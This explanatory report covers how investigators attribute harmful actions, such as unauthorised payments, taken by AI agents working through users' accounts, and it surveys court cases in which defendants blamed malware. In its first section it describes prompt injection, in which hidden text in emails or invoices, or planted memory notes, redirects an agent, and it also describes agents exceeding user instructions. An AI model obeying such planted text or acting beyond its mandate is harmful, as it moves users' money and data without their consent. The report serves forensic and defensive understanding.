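# Attributing harmful actions when an AI agent operates a user's account

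## What must be shown when an AI agent acts through someone's account

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. It carries out a task in several steps, with little or no approval at each one. Many agents work through a user's accounts, so the messages they send and the payments they make go out under the user's name. When such an action does harm, a bank's dispute desk, a company's security team or a court has to find out where the action came from, and the account records alone will point to the user.

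Suppose $4,800 leaves a user's bank account for a company the user has never heard of. The bank's log, a time-stamped record of events on its systems, shows a login with the correct password. The user says, "My agent did it." That may well be true, since the user had asked an agent that morning to pay the month's invoices. But the log could look the same whether the user asked for this payment, the agent confused two suppliers, or a stranger hid an instruction in one of the invoices.

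Banks already face versions of this problem. In *Scoop*, an October report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) described unvetted agents working inside customers' accounts and named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk. Mills explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that the customer has often handed over a username or password. According to Shrivastav, in *US Banks Detect Unauthorised AI Agents Inside Customer Accounts*, the banks struggle to tell a human user from an agent and to determine whether an agent has the customer's consent. Better detection software might solve the first problem, but it would do little for the second because a login contains no record of consent.

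### How an agent reaches the account

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) analyzes OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine, and describes an agent as a loop. A request comes in, either from the user or from a schedule that the user or the agent set up earlier. The software around the model, called the harness, adds the request to the model's context, which is the text the model processes before it produces any output. The context also includes standing instructions, stored memories and whatever the agent has fetched so far. The model then outputs text, which may include a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and the values to use with it, such as "pay", an amount and an account number. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the loop starts again.

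In the invoice example, the agent might go through the loop a dozen times as it searches the mailbox, opens an invoice, looks up the supplier, logs in to the bank, fills in the payment form and confirms the payment. The bank sees only the last few of these steps, and it can't see the agent's processing behind them.

The design of login systems is part of the reason. Standards such as OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect assume "a single authenticated principal", according to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers. The principal is the person or fixed machine identity on whose authority a session runs. This assumption fails when an agent uses the user's password, because a person set the task and a model chose each step, yet the bank still records one principal. As a result, a bank may see what a shopping agent spent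 but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference.

The transcript, which records the user messages, model outputs, tool calls and tool results of one session in order, may show what the shopper authorised. It is stored on the user's machine or with the provider (the company that runs the model or the agent service), so an investigator usually needs records from at least two places. Running the agent again can't easily replace these records. Gruber and Hilgert point out that identical inputs may leave different traces, because the model, the machine it works on and the changing context together determine what happens.

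### Three explanations and their older rivals

Once it is clear that the agent made the payment, three explanations remain.

User intent means that the user asked for the harmful act or knowingly accepted it. A plain request in the transcript is clear evidence of intent, but approvals are harder to interpret. OpenClaw can hold a high-risk tool call, such as a payment, until someone authorises it. A recorded approval shows that the user had the chance to stop the payment, but it doesn't prove that they knowingly accepted it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some users ignore such prompts or click through them passively. Whether the user read and understood the prompt depends on its wording and on how many others appeared that day.

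Model error means that the agent did something that neither the user nor any third party asked for. The agent may pursue a harmless request in a way the user didn't intend, or small mistakes may compound over a long task. For example, if the agent picks the wrong one of two similarly named suppliers early on, it can carry out every later step correctly and still pay the wrong company. An investigator who looks only at the payment step will find a well-formed payment to a real company.

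In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them. This is possible because trusted instructions and untrusted text reach the model through the same context, with no firm boundary between them. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden text that directs the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. Security writers call this indirect injection. When the user types the hostile text, they call it direct injection, but for attribution that is a form of user intent.

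The effect of the planted text matters more than its wording. *AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on defending agents against prompt injection, identifies an attack by what caused the tool call. In ordinary work, the main cause is the user's instruction, and outside material supplies evidence and values. Under injection, the outside material becomes the decisive cause. The test is therefore whether the user's task would still justify the call if outside material could supply only facts. If hidden text in an invoice orders an extra transfer, that transfer fails the test. A forged invoice with the fraudster's account number in the usual place is a less obvious case. The user asked the agent to pay invoices, and the document supplied a value but contained no instruction. A human clerk might have paid it too. This is ordinary invoice fraud, and an investigator who treats it as prompt injection will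 look for a planted command that never existed.

All of this presupposes that the agent made the payment. Three older possibilities would mean that it did not, or that it acted for someone other than the user:

- A thief with a stolen login can pay from another machine without touching the agent at all.
- Another person at the user's unlocked laptop can use the banking site, or can type a request to the agent, which will then appear in the transcript as a message from the user. OpenClaw also takes requests through WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, so control of a linked chat account may be enough.
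- Malware on the machine can use an open banking session, or change the files in which the agent keeps its settings and memory.

Brenner, Carrier and Henninger (2005), in *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases*, observe that blaming a named person is usually easier to rebut than blaming an unknown hacker. They cite an Ohio man who said that his brother-in-law had planted child pornography on his computer. The appeal court thought this unlikely because there were more than 14,000 pictures with many different dates and the brother-in-law had access for only a short time. Investigators cannot check when an unknown hacker had access in the same way, and they have the same problem with an unknown author of hidden text, though the text itself may survive.

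A harmful action can also have several causes. Suppose the user switched off payment approvals, a stranger planted an instruction, and the model followed it although its developer had trained it to ignore such text. All three contributed to the loss, and removing any one might have prevented it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that planted text can enter an agent's memory and shape its actions long after the original source has gone. For example, a false note that a supplier has changed banks might stay in memory for weeks. The transcript from the day of the payment would then contain a genuine request, a stored memory and a transfer, but no message from the attacker. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), a paper on tracing what drives an agent's decisions, treats retrieved memory as a separate driver from tool results and builds test cases for both.

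For such cases, "what caused the payment?" is too loose a question. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) makes the related point that each research method is designed to answer a question fixed in advance. Some methods diagnose where a task failed, some explain the action that occurred, and some look for an attack. Applied to the same transcript, they could identify the supplier mix-up, the user's request and the planted note respectively, and all be right.

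### Four questions that people confuse

In disputes about agents, people tend to treat four separate questions as one: which account the action came from, which software operated the account, whose instruction the software followed, and who is legally responsible.

The bank's log usually shows which account was used. It is harder to establish what operated the account, because a person, an agent and malware can all control the same browser. Even identifying the computer may not identify the person responsible. In 2003, a London jury acquitted the teenager Aaron Caffrey of a computer attack, although both sides agreed that it came from his machine.

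Only cases involving agents raise the question of whose instruction the software followed. Gruber and Hilgert describe the central problem as what the agent did "versus what the user requested, knew, or intended". What a user requested, knew and intended can differ. For example, a user may request a payment run without knowing that it includes a certain payee, and may know that an agent sometimes pays the wrong party without intending it to.

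A contract can assign legal responsibility regardless of how the other questions are answered. 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, a Korean news report of 21 November, describes Citibank's new online terms. If a customer gives an outside company's agent access to an account, the bank treats everything the agent does as the customer's own act, even after a hack. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, reported that major US banks were applying this rule to agents' mistakes as well as hacks. Under such terms, the user in the example might have to bear the $4,800 loss even though a stranger caused it. The terms determine who bears the loss, but an investigator can't treat them as evidence that the user made or wanted the payment.

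The rule itself is disputed. At the conference that PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. When Bank of America restricted agents in October, it was still working out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Albu also reports that officials think the law may need to be clearer about how customers authorise such systems and who is responsible for the results.

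### Act, mental state and proof

Criminal law generally requires a guilty act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*), and a defendant can contest either. Brenner and colleagues describe both approaches to the malware defence, the claim that malicious software, or someone using it, did the charged act. The defendant may say that someone else committed the crime entirely, or may concede the conduct but deny the state of mind, like an accountant who admits filing false tax returns but says that malware changed the figures without his knowledge. When an agent has access to the account, a user who says "a thief logged in" is denying the act. A user who says "my agent paid, using access I gave it, but I never knew of this payment" comes closer to denying the mental state, although whether an agent's act counts as the user's at all is a legal question.

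Different offences require different states of mind. A person intends a result if their purpose is to bring it about. They act knowingly if they are aware that the result is practically certain, or that some fact is true. They are reckless, as the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code defines it, if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Recklessness matters more when agents are involved, because a user who wants no harm can still leave an agent running with full payment rights after it has twice paid the wrong people. Evidence of recklessness would come more from settings, warnings and earlier incidents than from the request that preceded the payment.

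Criminal cases also require more certainty. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Courts do not calculate with percentages, but hypothetical figures can illustrate the difference. If there is a 60 percent chance that the user intended the payment, a 25 percent chance of model error and a 15 percent chance of prompt injection, a civil court may find that the user intended it, while a criminal court has ample room for doubt. If the chances are 40, 35 and 25 percent, intent is still the most likely single explanation, but the user probably did not intend the payment. A user who disputes the payment may therefore not need to establish whether model error or prompt injection caused it.

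A defendant needs much less evidence to raise a defence than to prove it. For the malware defence, Brenner and colleagues say, the defendant must offer at least some evidence that malware was on the computer, that someone else put it there and that the defendant did not know. The prosecution must then disprove that possibility beyond reasonable doubt, which in effect means proving a negative. Part of the defendant's task is easier for a user who blames an agent, because nobody needs to search the disk for a program the user installed openly and gave the password. The dispute is instead about which instructions the agent was following. Brenner and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately leave a computer unsecured so that they can use the defence later. A user could similarly send hostile text to their own inbox, so finding an injected instruction does not clear the user until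 someone has traced who put it there.

Tracing an action to its source requires provenance, a record of where each input, value or instruction came from and how it reached the action. Even a complete log can lack this information. For example, it may show that the agent entered a certain account number at 10:42 but not whether the number came from the user's message, an invoice or a stored memory.

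Chain of custody, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it, is a separate matter. In another British case of 2003, against Julian Green, prosecutors offered no evidence, apparently because the history of his computer did not rule out that someone else had planted the files. Agent records are open to the same objection. OpenClaw keeps most of its data in a folder in the user's home directory, where the user, the agent and any malware with the user's permissions can usually change it before an examiner makes a copy.

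## Court cases in which defendants blamed malware

In 2003, four defendants, three in England and one in Alabama, blamed malware for crimes that the authorities had traced to their computers. All four went free. One could show that a Trojan had reached his computer the day before the illegal files did, but another could not identify any malware.

### The cases of 2003

Karl Schofield's case, which concerned 14 indecent images of children on his computer, appears to have been the first. A defence expert found that the computer also contained a Trojan horse, a program that looks harmless but hides a malicious function. Pinsent Masons, a law firm that covered the case at the time, quoted Schofield as saying that the program had arrived the day before the images. Prosecutors accepted that the Trojan had probably downloaded the images and dropped the case in April 2003. By then Schofield had waited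 two years and had left Reading after vigilantes attacked him.

The order of events helped Schofield, because the Trojan could have fetched the files only if it arrived before them. But the order alone doesn't prove that it fetched anything. The program also had to be capable of doing so, and outsiders can't check that, since The Register's *Caffrey acquittal a setback for cybercrime prosecutions* still called it an "unnamed Trojan" when it looked back on the case that October.

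Police arrested Julian Green, a 45-year-old from Torquay, in November 2002 after finding 172 indecent images on his hard drive. With help from Legal Aid, he hired an examiner from the forensic firm Vogon, who found 11 Trojans on it. According to press reports collected by Brenner and colleagues, the Trojans connected to "inappropriate sites" whenever Green opened his browser, and had probably arrived in unsolicited emails. The prosecution offered no evidence at Exeter Crown Court in July 2003, so no jury considered the examiner's findings. *Driving a Trojan Horse and Cart through the Computer Misuse Act* (2004), an article for the technology law society SCL, dates the case to 2002, the year of the arrest.

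Accounts differ on why the prosecution gave up. Pinsent Masons, relying on press reports, wrote that the Crown accepted that the Trojans had probably downloaded the images. The prosecutor, David Sapieca, told the BBC that the Crown did not accept the defence expert's conclusions. He said there were already other problems with the computer's history, and that the Crown could not show that Green had downloaded the images. Sapieca was in a better position to know, so the case is weaker evidence that malware planted the files than its reputation suggests. It more clearly shows how a prosecution can fail when nobody can establish what happened on a computer. Before the prosecution gave up, Green had spent nine days in prison and three months in a bail hostel, and had lost custody of his daughter.

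Aaron Caffrey's case was the only one of the three English cases in which a jury had to decide whether to believe the malware story. According to Pinsent Masons, it was also the first jury trial in the UK under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. In September 2001, a denial-of-service attack, which floods a computer with traffic so that other people can't reach it, severely slowed the web systems of the Port of Houston. Prosecutors said the port was an accidental victim of Caffrey's attempt to knock a chatroom user called Bokkie offline, and that the attack passed through the port's server on its way to her. They said he targeted her because she had insulted Americans and his girlfriend was American.

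Neil Barrett, an expert witness for the prosecution, reported that Caffrey's computer held chat logs in which Caffrey apparently discussed the attack and its likely effect, the attack script, and logs of the script running. Barrett found no Trojan, no back door for remote control, no altered logs and no sign of an erasing tool. Caffrey, who belonged to a hacker group, accepted that the attack had come from his machine. He argued that other hackers had taken control of it through a Trojan, planted the evidence and left the Trojan to erase itself. The jury unanimously acquitted him on 17 October 2003, after three hours of deliberation.

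Very little supported the defendant's theory except his own testimony. Barrett wrote afterwards that the defence called no computer expert. Carmichael-Jones (2004), who was a director of Vogon, which had worked on the case, also noted in *Trojan Horses Complexities* that the court never heard the defence's expert evidence. One press report does mention evidence from a systems administrator that hackers could have planted a Trojan and removed every trace, but that would show only that it was possible.

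Jurors don't give reasons, so any explanation of the verdict is partly a guess. Munir Kotadia, a reporter who attended much of the first week, thought the jurors couldn't follow the technical evidence. The prosecution may also have claimed more than it needed to. Reports say it told the jury that no self-erasing Trojan existed, and jurors could doubt that without believing Caffrey. Graham Dellaway, an investigator who worked on the first case to use the defence, later said in an Open University recording that a virus could feasibly hide. Barrett made a narrower argument that was harder to answer, which was that erasing a Trojan should itself leave traces and Caffrey's disk had none.

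In the Alabama case, state prosecutors charged Eugene Pitts, an accountant, with nine counts of tax evasion and filing fraudulent returns, alleging that he had knowingly left out more than $630,000 of income over three years. Pitts blamed a virus, which he said had gone undetected until state investigators contacted him in 2000. The virus had apparently not affected any of the returns he prepared for clients. A jury acquitted him in August 2003, again after about three hours. Such a selective virus is possible but would be very odd, and Brenner and colleagues thought that the verdicts for Pitts and Caffrey both defied common sense.

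### What the defendant denies

A defendant who blames malware may deny the act or deny the guilty mind, and the choice affects what the prosecution has to prove. Caffrey's case shows how easily the two defences can be confused. In most reports of his defence, attackers controlled his computer and he did nothing. In another that Brenner and colleagues cite, he had unintentionally set off scripts that someone else had installed. To rebut the first account, prosecutors need evidence that Caffrey launched the attack. That evidence does little to rebut the second, which requires something like the chat logs to show what he knew. Kotadia raised a possibility that neither side argued, that Caffrey did attack Bokkie but had no idea how much damage the script would do.

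Brenner and colleagues treat all the early cases as denials of any involvement. Pitts's case fits that description poorly, because he blamed the virus only for the errors in his tax returns, not for filing them.

What Brenner and colleagues call the bot defence closely resembles a dispute about an agent. A bot here is an automated program that sends files to people in a chat room, usually after they type a set phrase. The defendant admits visiting the room, and perhaps typing the phrase, but denies wanting the illegal images that followed. This is harder to argue than the ordinary malware defence, because the defendant concedes having taken a risk and must persuade a jury that the result was still a surprise. People who use agents start from the same concession, because they switched the agent on.

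In an ordinary burglary trial, the claim that an unnamed stranger did it tends to fail, because prosecutors can point out that there was no plausible stranger. The same claim is more useful to a defendant who blames malware, because prosecutors have to admit that strangers take over computers every day. Brenner and colleagues give the example of the Doomjuice worm, which in February 2004 copied the source code of an earlier virus, MyDoom, onto infected machines, so thousands of innocent people could have appeared to own the virus author's working files. Prosecutors therefore have to show that what the defendant alleges did not happen on that particular computer.

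### How prosecutors answer

One way prosecutors can answer a malware defence is to point to the defendant's expertise. Someone who works in computer security, runs a firewall and keeps antivirus software up to date is less likely to be a victim of malware than someone who opens every attachment. Brenner and colleagues expect the defence to object that this is character evidence, which US Federal Rule of Evidence 404 generally bars when it is used to show that a person acted in character. They answer that computer skill is not a character trait, and that the same rule lets prosecutors use a person's other acts to show knowledge or the absence of a mistake.

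The argument that a skilled user would have noticed malware can backfire. If a police examiner finds a Trojan only after the defendant raises the issue, the defence can ask how an amateur should have spotted what a professional missed. Richard, Case and colleagues (2020) argue in *Digital Investigation and the Trojan Defense, Revisited* that sophisticated modern malware can defeat almost any precautions an ordinary user takes. If they are right, a defendant's expertise is much weaker evidence than it was in 2004. Expertise also proves less in cases involving agents, because a skilled user may give an agent wider access than a beginner would dare to.

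Prosecutors can also look for a motive and a pattern of use. In *People v. Timberlake*, a 2004 California case, a computer held more than 30,000 images, most of them sexual, and about 1,640 of those showed people who were or appeared to be juveniles. The appeal court reasoned that only someone with free access to the machine would have had time to collect so many, and that a mistyped web address could not explain them. Carefully organized folders and encryption also suggest that a person collected the files deliberately. Barrett compared a suspect's lawful and unlawful use of the computer to see whether both followed the same habits.

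Brenner and colleagues most strongly recommend that prosecutors respond by attacking the factual basis of the claim. They advise examiners to search for malware before anyone mentions it and, if they find some, to work out whether it could have done what the defendant says. They also suggest asking a suspect early on who else uses the computer and whether it has ever had a Trojan, because the answers make it harder to produce a new story at trial. They would require advance notice of a malware defence, as the federal courts and more than forty states already do for alibis, so that prosecutors have time for a proper examination. In 2004 most notice rules did not mention malware, so a defendant could plausibly argue that they did not apply.

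Richard and colleagues dispute how much an unsuccessful search proves. Some malware runs only in a computer's working memory and never touches the disk, so it vanishes when police switch the machine off, as their standard procedure long required. An examiner who then searches the disk will find no trace of it. This weakens the inference the prosecution wanted the jury to draw from a clean disk, though it doesn't make Caffrey's story true.

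### Ten years of American cases

Brenner and colleagues suspected that the defence succeeded because jurors were unfamiliar with computers, and that its success would not last. Steel (2014), in *Technical Soddi Defenses*, checked this prediction against ten years of US case law. "Soddi" is lawyers' slang for "some other dude did it", and Steel applied it to defendants who blamed malware, other people at the keyboard or strangers on an open wireless network. He found no published criminal case since 2004 in which such a claim was the main defence and the defendant was acquitted.

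In *United States v. Kuchinski* (2006), investigators had found about 19,000 illegal images in the browser cache, a folder where the browser automatically stores copies of the pages it displays. The appeal court held that a person who doesn't know about cache files, and can't reach or control them, does not possess them merely because they are on the disk. Prosecutors would need other evidence of control. The ruling might have changed the outcome of cases in which defendants blamed malware, but according to Steel, later courts applied it narrowly in those cases. It still matters for AI agents, because a browser that an agent operates fills its cache with pages the user may never have seen.

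In the Texas case *Wise v. State* (2012), the defendant's computer held deleted images in free space, the part of a disk that the system has marked as available for reuse. Wise argued that viruses on the machine could have downloaded them, or that they came from a previous owner, since he had bought the computer at a flea market. One appeal court overturned his conviction, but a higher court restored it. The higher court thought it made no sense that a virus would be designed to leave pictures in free space, and it gave little weight to the flea-market story, which came from Wise's brother and lacked detail. It also relied on a large collection of child erotica and on browsing records that matched the charge.

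The weakest part of that decision is its reasoning about the purpose of viruses. Malware can use a computer as temporary storage and delete the files afterwards, which would leave them where investigators found them. The browsing records are much better evidence because they concern what someone did on this particular computer.

In *United States v. Miller* (2008) the evidence was better still. Miller had a removable Zip disk with about 1,200 pornographic images, some 20 of them of children. He said that a virus might have downloaded the images of children, or that someone might have stolen his logins and card numbers. But he admitted collecting the adult images, and the examination showed that both kinds had been copied at the same time, over several sessions. A virus would have had to add the images of children whenever Miller was adding adult ones. Richard and colleagues report that the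 FBI agent had told Miller that a virus could not do this. The agent's general claim is now doubtful, but the evidence from the copying times doesn't depend on it.

Timing of that kind distinguishes a user from a remote hacker, who has no reason to work the same hours. It would be less helpful in a dispute about an agent, because a prompt injection takes effect during the user's own session, between actions the user did request.

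In *United States v. Gardner* (2012), the defendant blamed either his brother, who had access to the computer and to an account that logged in automatically, or a virus that examiners had found. The judge excluded the passages about a Trojan from the defence expert's report because only speculation suggested that an outsider had broken in. The judge ruled that the expert's conclusion was "at best, not relevant" and would confuse the jury. Caffrey's jurors heard a theory with no more physical support, but it came mainly from Caffrey himself, and a defendant's own account is harder for a judge to exclude than an expert's guess.

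A jury rejected the malware defence in *United States v. Solon*. Investigators in Wyoming traced five illegal videos to Solon's use of Limewire, a file-sharing program. He admitted installing Limewire and using it to get a copy of the game *Grand Theft Auto*, but said that malware was responsible for the videos. The jury convicted him in 2008, and an appeals court upheld the verdict. Because Solon had admitted installing and using the program, there was very little left that malware could explain.

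Steel also reports an angry dispute in that trial over the defence expert, who billed more than $10,000 for three days' work. The judge told the jury that he had stopped her from submitting excessive bills but had never stopped her examination. Whoever was right, the dispute shows how much this defence depends on who pays for the examination. Green's lawyer thought his client would have had little chance without Vogon.

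One of the best-known American cases, that of Matthew Bandy, never produced a verdict on the malware claim. Prosecutors in Arizona charged Bandy, who was 16, with uploading illegal images to a Yahoo group and possessing others on his computer and a CD. A defence expert found what she believed was a Trojan, and Richard and colleagues reported more than 200 infected files. According to Steel, examiners later found that the malware had arrived after the dates of the offence and could not download images secretly. They also found relevant web searches, and registration details that linked Bandy to the Yahoo account.

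Bandy pleaded guilty to lesser charges of distributing pornography to minors. Prosecutors explained that 90 years in prison would have been too harsh for someone of his age with no record. Richard and colleagues say the expert's findings helped him get this result, which may well be true. But a plea bargain can reflect mercy, publicity, cost or doubt, so Bandy's doesn't establish whether the Trojan was responsible. Nor does the number of infected files, because one program that was present on the relevant day and could download images would have been stronger evidence than 200 that didn't meet those conditions.

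Michael Fiola worked for a Massachusetts state agency, which noticed heavy internet use on his work laptop. Prosecutors charged him with possessing child pornography in August 2007 and dropped the case in 2008, but he did not get his job back. Richard and colleagues wrongly call this an acquittal. Steel thought the defence report overreached because it declared with "100% certainty" that viruses and Trojans had compromised the laptop but named no malware with a known connection to such images. The state's examination, made by staff who were not forensic specialists, has never become public. Steel concluded that whether malware was to blame could not be determined from the available material.

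Steel found the same faulty argument in several defence reports: the computer had malware on it, someone could in theory write malware that downloads illegal images, and the computer had illegal images on it, so the malware downloaded them. Nothing in this argument connects the particular malware found on the computer to the images. *People v. Dominguez*, a 2004 California case that Brenner and colleagues cite, is a simple example. Examiners found two viruses on the computer, and the appeal court dismissed both because neither had anything to do with the images.

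Steel would have the defence run the malware to see what it does, or analyse its code to see what it can do. For a Trojan that gives an outsider full control, he would want proof that it was active at the relevant time and that the disputed activity did not fit the defendant's other behaviour. This is sound advice for an examiner trying to find out what happened, but it is too strict as a rule for trials, because the prosecution has the burden of disproving the defence.

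People can make Steel's faulty argument about agents too: the agent read a web page with hostile text, hostile text can redirect agents, and the agent did something harmful, so the text must have caused the harmful action. An investigator would still have to show that this particular text could have produced this particular action, and that the agent read the text before acting.

### Why civil defendants did better

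The same kind of claim largely defeated the music and film industries when they sued people for sharing files. By 2007 the Recording Industry Association of America had filed an estimated 30,000 lawsuits, and one judgment had reached $9,250 per song. The plaintiffs recorded the internet address from which someone had shared a file, got the subscriber's name from the internet provider, and sued the subscriber. Steel recounts that from 2006 courts increasingly refused to assume that the subscriber was the person who had shared the file.

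Record companies sued Tammie Marson, a cheerleading teacher, over shared music. Her students and her daughter's friends often used her home computer, and her wireless network was open. The companies could not show which of these people had shared the music, and dropped the suit. In *Capitol Records v. Foster* (2007), they also dropped the case, and had to pay the defendant's legal fees. In a 2012 case about adult films, a New York federal court compared the internet subscriber to a person who pays a telephone bill, since paying the bill does not show who made a particular call. One defendant in that case had closed an internet account after a hacker got into it, and the alleged download came later.

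These results seem surprising because a civil claimant needs much less certainty than a prosecutor. Steel attributes them to the claimants' inability to seize and examine the defendants' computers, which left them with little more than an internet address. In a criminal case, police can take the machine, and what they find there usually defeats the defence. So the quality of the evidence mattered more than the standard of proof. However, few of the civil defendants specifically blamed malware, and the New York court also objected that the film studios had avoided court fees by suing many people together. The suits are therefore better evidence of the problems with weak identification than of whether judges find malware stories convincing.

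A bank that has only its own login records is in a similar position to the record companies, because it can identify the account holder but can't search the customer's machine.

### Proving who used the laptop

In *United States v. William Pothier* (1st Cir. 2019), a federal appeals court reversed a conviction because prosecutors had not shown who used a laptop. The case did not involve malware, but it is an important American decision since Steel's review. Police had traced illegal downloads to an internet connection in Pothier's name at an apartment in Exeter, New Hampshire. Three people received mail there: Pothier, Josephine Pritchard, and someone called Balis, whose first name investigators never learned. The laptop, which Pothier admitted was his, was in the living room and had no password.

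The laptop held a file-sharing program, a file-shredding program and seven illegal videos. Six were in a temporary folder that Windows hides by default and one was in the recycle bin, so an innocent user might not have noticed them. Investigators knew the exact times of the downloads but could not show that Pothier had used the laptop on any of those dates. They never checked where he was on those days, although he worked in New York at least four days a month and kept an apartment there.

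The court described two stories that fitted all of this evidence. In one, Pothier downloaded the videos, left the laptop unprotected in a shared room, and did nothing to hide it or run the shredding program during the fifteen minutes that police were knocking on his door. In the other, Pritchard or Balis used the laptop while Pothier was away. They would not have set a password because that would have alerted him, and neither was there to destroy the evidence when the police arrived. The court held that choosing between these stories beyond reasonable doubt "would require guesswork", and it blamed the prosecution for failing to collect readily available evidence.

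The decision followed the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. James Lowe* (2015), which also reversed a conviction involving a laptop without a password in a shared home. That laptop held hundreds of illegal files and had three possible users. In *United States v. Moreland* (2011), the Fifth Circuit had found the evidence insufficient where several people shared a computer and the images were in leftover disk space outside any particular user's folders. Wise's images were in a similar place, but the Texas court had the browsing records and the collection of erotica to connect him to them.

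*United States v. Smith* (2014) had the opposite result. Smith shared his laptop with roommates and blamed one of them for 26 illegal videos. A jury convicted him, the trial judge threw out the verdict for lack of evidence, and the Fifth Circuit reinstated the conviction. Steel explains that the jurors heard the roommates deny using the laptop and could decide whether to believe them. In *Pothier*, neither Pritchard nor Balis testified, and both stories were consistent with all the testimony from the prosecution's witnesses.

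Such convictions are still possible after *Pothier*. The same court, the First Circuit, rejected claims of insufficient evidence and upheld convictions in *United States v. Torres-Monje* (2021) and *United States v. Royle* (2023). On appeal, judges view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and ask only whether a rational jury could have convicted. An appeal court that upholds a conviction such as Solon's has therefore decided that jurors were entitled to reject the malware story, not that the story was false.

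Applied to a dispute about an agent, *Pothier* would count against inferring that a user did something just because it was done from her account. Evidence of where the user was would settle less, however. Evidence that Pothier was in New York at the time of a download might have cleared him, since as far as anyone knew, the laptop could only be used by someone sitting in front of it. A user can start an agent in the morning and be on a plane when it makes a payment. Her absence shows that she did not make the payment herself, but not what she had told the agent to do.

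### Cases that leave no public decision

Reported decisions are a poor sample of the cases in which defendants blame malware. In the United States, prosecutors generally can't appeal against a jury's acquittal, so an acquittal rarely produces a written opinion. Smith's case is on record only because the judge intervened after the jury had convicted him, and the judge's order could be appealed. Pitts's case is known from newspaper reports. Steel found no published acquittals, which is roughly what one would expect even if juries had sometimes accepted the defence. That finding is good evidence that the defence rarely wins on appeal, but much weaker evidence of how often it wins at trial.

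Cases with strong claims that someone else was responsible also tend to end before trial. Steel describes several in which police searched a home, found nothing, and discovered that a neighbour had been using the household's wireless network. In another case he describes, a Minnesota man named Ardolf broke into his neighbours' network, downloaded child pornography and sent threats to the Vice President in their name. The neighbours called in the FBI, and Ardolf went to prison. The neighbours never had to argue in court that someone else was responsible. Schofield's case would also have gone unnoticed if the press had not been interested.

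A guilty plea can also leave a malware claim untested, whether the claim is weak or true. Brenner and colleagues mention a man, known publicly only as Jack, who said that a browser hijacker, a program that changes browser settings and redirects people to other sites, had put 12 illegal pictures on his laptop. Police found no pornography in his house, but some of the pictures were in a part of the disk where, according to one press account, browsing alone would not have left them. He pleaded guilty, so no court ruled on his claim about the hijacker. He received three years' probation and later said his lawyer had warned him of a much longer sentence if he went to trial.

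A confession from the supposed culprit does not always settle who was responsible, either. In *People v. Lindstrom* (2009), a man wrote a letter admitting he had downloaded illegal images on his roommate's computer. He later said the roommate had told him what to write, and he had agreed because the roommate had helped him when he was homeless. The court convicted the letter writer of perjury.

Specialists differ on how often defendants blame malware. *The first 10 years of the Trojan Horse defence* (Bowles and Hernandez-Castro, 2015), a survey of cases from around the world, reported that it had become common for people accused of computer crimes to do so. Steel, writing at almost the same time, found that defendants rarely blamed malware outside child pornography cases. Both could be right, since a suspect may blame a virus in a police interview and drop the claim before trial. The survey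 also includes cases in which the defence failed. Richard and colleagues cite one of them, in which a court convicted Mark Rawlinson after rejecting his claim that a virus had downloaded about a thousand pornographic pictures.

English trials are especially hard to count because Crown Court juries give no reasons and most trials never appear in the law reports. In *R v F (2025)*, an expert witness's account of an English case in which the defendant abandoned his hacking claim at trial, Ali (2025) adds that experts often never learn how their cases ended. An examiner may find a Trojan and explain what it could and could not have done, but not hear whether the jury accepted that explanation.

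## How examiners have tested malware claims on seized devices

Ali's account of his own case, *R v F*, covers the examination of two phones from the first paperwork to the verdict. Ruling out a hacker did not settle a question about intent.

### Two phones in *R v F*

Police in England arrested a man whom Ali calls F in early 2022, after a tip from the US National Centre for Missing and Exploited Children. A detective trained in digital forensics found indecent images of children, of every grade of seriousness, on F's iPhone and Android phone. The charges included "making" such images, which in English law covers downloading them. F said someone had hacked his phones, and Ali joined the case as an expert witness.

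Ali first checked the paperwork to see whether hacking was possible. The defence relied on a phone bill that seemed to show unusual data use while F was in police custody. Ali explained that mobile networks add up data use and bill it in batches, and that the figures fitted the background activity of an idle phone. F had also received warnings that some of his passwords had leaked, so the defence suggested that an intruder had planted the images through his accounts. But the images were in an app that requires control of a phone number, not a password. Another app, which F admitted using, contained a conversation soliciting sexual services from a child.

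Breaking into the phones themselves would have required zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the manufacturer does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Those flaws sell for millions of dollars, and F's two phones ran different operating systems. Their software was so recent that the police, even with the phones in their possession, had to wait months before they could copy the data. These facts make a remote attack very unlikely, but they have no bearing on F's later story that a friend picked up an unlocked phone.

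Ali then examined forensic images of the phones, which are copies of the stored data that an examiner can search without altering the original. He looked for indicators of compromise, such as files or web addresses with known links to spyware, first by hand and then with Amnesty International's Mobile Verification Toolkit. He found matches on the iPhone that could have been mistaken for evidence of compromise, but they were all among the small website icons that the Safari browser saves. Ali concluded that F had been reading about cybersecurity and monitoring tools. The iPhone had not contacted an attacker's server, and nobody had jailbroken it (removed Apple's restrictions), which the monitoring tools needed in order to work. The Android phone showed no sign of tampering either.

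With a hacker ruled out, Ali still had to explain how so many files had reached the phones. He found most of them in the cache of Telegram, a messaging app. When someone posts a video or picture to a Telegram group, the app automatically saves the first few seconds on each member's phone, or the whole file if it is small enough. F had asked to join a group, someone had added him, and the app had then saved what other members posted. Ali concluded that F had probably copied some of the material on purpose, but that Telegram had downloaded "the vast majority" without F intending it.

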